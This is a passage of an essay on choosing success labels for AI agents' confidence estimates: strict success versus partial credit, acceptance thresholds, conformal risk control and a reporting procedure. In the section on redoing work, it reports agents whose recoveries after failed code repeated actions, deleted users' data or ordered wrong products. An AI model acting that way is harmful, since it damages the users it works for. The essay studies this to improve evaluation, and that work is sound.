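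A researcher who can choose the label after seeing the results can also make a favored method look good. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each of 14 methods ranked in the top three on question-answering tests. Perplexity, a length-adjusted version of negative log-likelihood, did so 12.5% of the time when the label was an average over several language-model judges and 44.4% of the time with the label most favorable to it. A method that used only the answer's length rose from 31.2% to 56.2%.

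They recommend calculating the AUROC separately for several judges and averaging the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of a method's average score could reach 0.04, about as large as many differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. They also suggest tasks with exact checks, such as programs with unit tests. Both remedies make the labels more reliable, but neither determines the pass line. If a program passes three of four tests, someone still has to decide whether three is enough.

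### Rank correlation on agents' runs

Oh and colleagues report both AUROC and rank correlations for agents on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, but their labels were binary. The table shows the results for negative log-likelihood averaged over each run. The two models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, have since been superseded.

| Agent and domain | Success rate | AUROC | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
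| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | .597 | .169 | .138 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7% | .624 | .214 | .176 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 44.7% | .469 | −.054 | −.044 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | .645 | .093 | .076 |

The highest AUROC belongs to Kimi-K2.5 in the telecom domain, yet its Spearman correlation is less than half that of GPT-4.1 in the same domain and is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference comes from the success rate p. If an estimator has no ties, the average rank of the successes is higher than that of the failures by n × (AUROC − ½), where n is the number of runs. With binary labels, this leads to

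Spearman correlation ≈ √(12p(1 − p)) × (AUROC − ½)

The formula reproduces all four Spearman values in the table to within about .001, so those correlations contain no information beyond the AUROC and the success rate. At a success rate of 96.5%, even a perfect ranking would have a correlation of only about .32.

Ties can make AUROC and Spearman correlation rank two estimators differently on the same runs. For GPT-4.1 in the retail domain, the agent's stated confidence had a lower AUROC than negative log-likelihood (.575 against .597) but a higher Spearman correlation (.179 against .169). Without ties, the formula would give a correlation of about .13 for stated confidence, so the agent probably stated many of the same confidence values repeatedly.

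The telecom result for Kimi-K2.5 also depends on only four failures, because the model succeeded on 96.5% of the 114 tasks. If 5% of the labels were wrong at random, about 60% of the recorded failures would really be successes, and a true AUROC of .645 would be measured as about .56. With equal numbers of successes and failures, the same error rate would lower it only to .63.

Ten of the 44 agent benchmarks that Oh and colleagues surveyed check milestones, so they could supply graded labels for a real comparison.

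## Matching the label to the decision

Someone reading an agent's confidence usually has to decide whether to accept the result, check it, have the agent redo it, or have a person finish it. The right choice depends on what complete and incomplete work is worth to whoever decides. If the label records that value, an honest forecast of the label is the expected value of accepting the run.

### Five accepted runs and three users

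Suppose an office manager accepts every run that estimator A gives a confidence of at least 0.7. Of the ten invented runs, the manager would accept runs 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. Two of these are complete and three lack one part. The table shows the average value of the accepted runs at this and other thresholds, if a complete run is worth 1.

| Accept at | Runs accepted | Complete | Incomplete runs worth their share | Incomplete runs worth 0 | Incomplete runs worth −1 |
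|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .9 | 2 | 1 | .88 | .50 | 0 |
| .8 | 4 | 2 | .88 | .50 | 0 |
| .7 | 5 | 2 | .85 | .40 | −.20 |
| .6 | 7 | 3 | .82 | .43 | −.14 |

Extracting data from documents can be a task of the first kind. If an agent fills in 17 of an invoice's 20 fields and leaves three blank, a clerk has to type only those three. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) accordingly uses a graded loss for extraction. But the value is proportional only if the clerk can see which fields need fixing, and a wrong account number looks just like a right one.

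A security repair is usually useless until it is complete. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent must fix a login system that lets people in without a password. The tests require the system to reject both an empty password and a null one (no value at all). A patch that handles only one still lets an attacker in.

Partial work can also cost money. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time for a trip with a €1,500 budget. The total exceeds the budget, so the agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. A checkpoint grader might give half credit for the flight, even though the traveler has lost €900.

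The second and third users can both use strict success as the label, because each cares only whether a run is complete, but they need different thresholds. The third user gains from accepting a run only if its chance of success is above 50%. Only two of the five runs in the example (40%) were complete, so a well-calibrated estimator's confidence would have been too low for this user to accept them.

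If doing nothing is harmless but partial work is harmful, neither strict success nor partial credit is enough. The traveler would rank a complete trip first, no booking second and a flight without the rest of the trip last. The labels for these outcomes could be 1, 0.5 and 0, so an agent that did nothing would score higher than one that did half the work.

### Accepting or checking

Checking makes sense when it costs less than the mistakes it is expected to prevent. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that, with calibrated confidence, the best threshold for accepting a result is

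1 − (cost of checking / cost of an error)

If a check takes 5 minutes and an undetected omission leads to 25 minutes of lost time, the manager should accept a run when its chance of success is at least 80%. This threshold assumes checking removes every error. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) also subtracts from the threshold the chance that a result is still wrong after review. If that chance is 10%, the threshold falls to 70%, because an unreliable check is less useful. No single threshold suits every use, since the checking time, the time lost to an omission and the chance of error after review all vary.

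When the loss is proportional to the missing work, the same rule applies to expected credit instead of the chance of success. Suppose a run has an expected credit of 85% and a 40% chance of being complete, and the threshold is 80%. A manager who can use partial work should accept the run, but one who needs the whole task done should check it.

Confusing the two quantities has the same effect as using a biased estimator. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias in confidence raises the expected cost. If confidence is 35 points too high, as A's is on average for strict success, a threshold of 80% accepts runs with as little as a 45% chance of success.

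Near misses are probably also the hardest failures for a reviewer to catch. In the user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people reviewing a computer agent's steps missed small errors with large consequences. A reviewer could easily overlook a missing lunch order in the same way. A new display helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

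Some systems leave the decision to the agent. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models, most of them now old or small, make predictions such as whether a customer would cancel a hotel booking, then choose whether to act on the prediction or pass the case to a person. GPT-5-mini was about equally likely to do either when its accuracy was 53%, while two Llama and Mixtral models were still more likely to pass cases on when their accuracy was very high. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that an error was four times as bad as asking for help raised its share of correct choices only from 62% to 64%, but adding extended reasoning raised it to 79%. Whoever deploys an agent should therefore test how confident it must be before it acts, even if its confidence is well calibrated.

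### Redoing the work or handing it over

If the agent can start again from a clean state, the only loss in redoing a run is time. Otherwise, the second attempt starts with the first one's changes still in place. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied recorded runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which agents write code to shop, send messages and make payments. They looked at cases where the code failed after making some of its changes and the agent carried on.

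Of 143 confirmed cases with a clear outcome, 30 led to a harmful recovery. After weighting for how they sampled the runs, the researchers estimate a rate of 24.6% (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). In two thirds of the harmful recoveries, the agent repeated something it had already done. In the others, it deleted a user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. The agent had not repaired the damage by the end of the run in any of the 30 cases.

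Most of these models are old, and some of the wrong orders might have happened without the earlier failure. Still, the figures are a good reason not to assume that retrying is harmless. If someone may redo a run, its label should reflect what the agent leaves behind as well as what it finishes.

Partial work can also be worth less than the share completed suggests. In *DeliverBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional projects with several stages, agents build on their own earlier files, so uncorrected errors carry into later work. If the first of four files is wrong, a person may have to redo all four. But an agent can repair an early file later. A label for the finished package should therefore be based on the final versions, while someone who takes over midway needs a label for the work at that point.

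### The case for strict success

Supporters of strict success can argue that it is easy to interpret. A success rate of 30% means that 30% of the runs met every requirement, and a designer cannot raise it by adding easy checkpoints. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* adds that only the eventual outcome of a long task is well defined, although that outcome can be graded.

The clarity depends on a precise task. Anthropic recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. As a counterexample, it cites some tasks used by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. These told agents to reach a certain score, but the grader required them to exceed it, so agents that followed the instructions failed.

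The argument about inflation has better support. *Terminal-RSI* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to complete tasks on a computer's command line. The first reward it used was the number of checks a run passed, divided by a fixed number for that type of task. Across 4,352 runs, failed runs received 50.09% of all reward. Of these failed runs, 48 passed every scenario check that was carried out but failed the final test of success.

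The researchers then changed the reward to

reward = S + P / (P + D)

Here S is 1 for strict success and 0 otherwise, P is the number of checks passed, and D is a constant for the type of task. Every failure now earns less than 1, and every success earns at least 1. When the researchers rescored the same runs, the failed runs received 28.72% of the reward.

The invented runs behave similarly. Under plain credit, the seven failures account for 3.5 of the 6.5 points, or 54%. When P is the number of finished parts and D is 4, their share falls to 32%.

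This warning is about training and applies less directly to scoring confidence. Failures can receive a large share of the reward simply because most runs fail, and rescoring finished runs cannot show whether the new reward trains a better agent. But if a developer uses predicted credit to choose which runs to keep or learn from, near misses will compete with successes in the same way.

Strict success is the right label when incomplete work has no value, or when all incomplete work is about equally harmful. In other cases, its simplicity is still a reason to use it, but a weaker one.

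### The case for credit

Partial credit separates near misses from runs that achieved almost nothing, whereas strict success counts both as failures. For this reason, *OSWorld 2.0* replaced the pass/fail scores of its predecessor, which had shorter tasks.

A pass/fail label can discard a lot of information. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of benchmarks for research work, failed runs passed an average of 52% to 66% of their test cases, depending on the agent. These averages could mean that agents tend to fail on a single criterion, as the paper suggests, but they could also come from a mix of near misses and runs that achieved very little. Telling these apart requires the partial score of each run.

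Credit is most useful when success is rare. Before training, the *Terminal-RSI* model completed none of the 46 long terminal tasks in a benchmark, but averaged 0.21 in credit. After training, it completed five and averaged 0.37. AUROC for strict success is undefined when there are no successes. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) uses credit, weighted by how critical each subtask is, as the main measure in such cases.

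The weak premise in the argument for partial credit is that more progress is always more valuable. Anthropic gives the example of a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund, and calls this meaningfully better than failing immediately. It is better for a developer, because the failure shows which step to fix, and it may save a few minutes for a colleague who takes over the case, but it still leaves the customer without a refund.

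Credit also requires more judgments than an overall verdict. Qin and colleagues note that earlier work found judgments of individual steps sensitive to how labels were defined and to judge bias. Credit is therefore a good default for diagnosing agents, and a good label for deciding whether to accept their work when someone can show that the partial results are usable.

### Reporting both

The same checks can produce both a pass/fail label and a partial score. *ClawForge* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, reports the share of tasks that passed every required check and a weighted average of the checks. *WebArena-Pro* also publishes a partial score, which does not affect its success rate. Rupawalla reports both measures for the banking tasks, where which model did better sometimes depended on the measure.

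There is little reason to publish results for only one of these labels when comparing agents. A single confidence number generally cannot be calibrated for both, so an agent that serves both kinds of user should state a separate forecast for each label.

Publishing both scores also lets researchers emphasize whichever looks better. They should name the main label in advance and present the score against the other label as additional information.

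### An exam that pays less for partial knowledge

A label can also give partial work some credit, but less than the fraction of the task completed. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Vietnam's national school-leaving exam has marked some questions this way since 2025. Each of these questions contains four statements that the candidate must judge true or false.

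| Correct statements | Proportional mark | Official mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | .25 | .10 |
| 2 | .50 | .25 |
| 3 | .75 | .50 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

On the invented runs, the official scale lowers the average label from 0.65 to 0.51, so A looks overconfident by 14 points. The five runs accepted at 0.7 average 0.70 on this scale, compared with 0.85 under proportional credit and 0.40 under strict success.

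Such a scale can be based on the time it takes to finish someone else's work. Suppose a person needs an hour for the office task, 15 minutes for each of its four parts, and another 15 minutes to find out what an agent left undone. A run with three finished parts then saves 30 minutes of the hour, so its label is 0.5. A run with two saves 15 minutes, so its label is 0.25, and a run with one saves nothing, so its label is 0. These labels are almost the same as the official marks, and a manager could replace the assumed times with measured ones.

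The scale rewards getting every statement in a question right. On one biology exam, the model Qwen3.5-27B judged 11 of 16 statements correctly. It got 3, 2, 3 and 3 right across the four questions and earned 1.75 points. A fixed string of answers, chosen without reading the questions, also got 11 right, but it earned 2.35 points because its correct answers were split 2, 4, 1 and 4. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that institutions use such marks to avoid giving credit for knowledge they cannot rely on, but here the fixed string earned the higher mark because its correct answers happened to be grouped in the same questions.

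For agents, the equivalent problem is how a designer divides work into tasks. If the room and invitations were one task and lunch and expenses another, forgetting lunch would count against only the second. The scale should therefore treat parts as one block only if the user needs them together.

An agent has to know the scale to forecast these marks correctly, because expected credit alone is not enough. A run that is certain to finish three parts has an expected mark of 0.50. A run that is equally likely to finish two or four parts has the same expected credit, but its expected mark is 0.625.

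### A risk guarantee for a graded loss

A user can set a limit on the average loss instead of choosing a confidence threshold from known losses. Conformal risk control uses labeled past runs to find a threshold that keeps the expected loss on a new run below a target α. The loss is often 1 for accepting a wrong result and 0 otherwise, but the method also works with graded losses.

Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *Pause and Reflect*, give a version that fits this problem. The loss is 0 if the user does not accept the run, and 1 − credit if they do. With n past runs, the user picks the lowest threshold at which

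average loss over all n runs ≤ α − (1 − α)/n

and accepts new runs with confidence above it. The last term is a safety margin for the small sample.

With the ten invented runs and a target of 20%, the limit is 0.2 − 0.8/10 = 0.12. A threshold of 0.6 accepts the same five runs as before. Three of them have a loss of 0.25, so the average over all ten is 0.075. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 adds a half-finished run and raises the average to 0.125, which is above the limit. If the loss is 1 for any incomplete run, the threshold has to be 0.8, and only two runs qualify. Ten runs are also too few for any target below about 9%, because the limit would be negative.

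The guarantee in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) requires that the loss have a known maximum and never rise as the threshold becomes stricter. A user worried about damage therefore has to set a maximum loss, which is easy for a travel budget but hard for deleted data. The old and new runs must also be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) also requires any trained model involved to stay fixed. Updating the agent or giving it a new kind of task can violate these conditions.

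Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee applies only to the average over all runs, including those the user declines. In the strict version of the example, one of the two accepted runs is incomplete. Gu and colleagues tested their method on mathematics and factual questions with right-or-wrong labels. The graded version still needs an empirical test.

Kotte instead limits the average loss among accepted outputs, with a stated probability that the limit holds. This is closer to what most users want, but a stricter threshold can raise that average. In the invented set, raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 increases the share of incomplete runs among those accepted from 57% to 60%. Kotte's procedure does not require the loss to fall steadily as the threshold rises. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) doesn't require this either, but it adds a small excess risk that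 shrinks with more data.

Kotte also calculates the smallest share of outputs that any such method must hold back when the average loss exceeds the target:

(average loss − target) / (1 − target)

For the ten runs and a target of 20%, this is 19% if the loss is missing credit and 63% if it is strict failure. The choice of label can therefore determine whether automation is worthwhile. A fixed threshold can also fail when the data changes. In Kotte's tests with older open models, the loss exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases when the threshold came from one dataset and the outputs from another.

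### A reporting procedure

A study of agents' confidence can avoid most of these problems with five steps.

1. **Fix the label and pass line before the runs.** The researchers should say whose decision the label represents and what incomplete work is worth to that person. Otherwise they could choose the pass line afterward to get the result they want.

2. **Ask the agent for that quantity.** For strict success, the question could be: "What is the probability that all four parts will be complete? Partial completion counts as failure." For credit, the prompt should ask for the expected share of the work and give the weights. If the label uses a scale like Vietnam's, the prompt should include the scale.

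3. **Publish the result of every criterion in every run, next to the confidence.** Readers can then apply their own weights and gates. The table of ten invented runs would fail this test, because it gives only the number of finished parts. A reader who needs the room more than the lunch cannot tell which runs would be acceptable. The results should also mark criteria that the grader could not judge.

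4. **Show the scores at several pass lines.** Gill and colleagues order their measures of completion from strictest to loosest, which makes it easy to see how much a result depends on the standard. Each line needs its number of successes and failures, and the report should mark the line chosen in advance. Where no pass line is natural, as in the engineering tasks of *OWE-Bench*, forecasts of the graded result are more informative.

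5. **State how many runs were unfinished and which label they received.** Readers also need to know whether the researchers dropped any of these runs and whether completed parts earned credit. If stopping halfway can cause harm, the label should include it. An agent that reaches its step limit after buying the flight but before booking the hotel has already spent the traveler's money.
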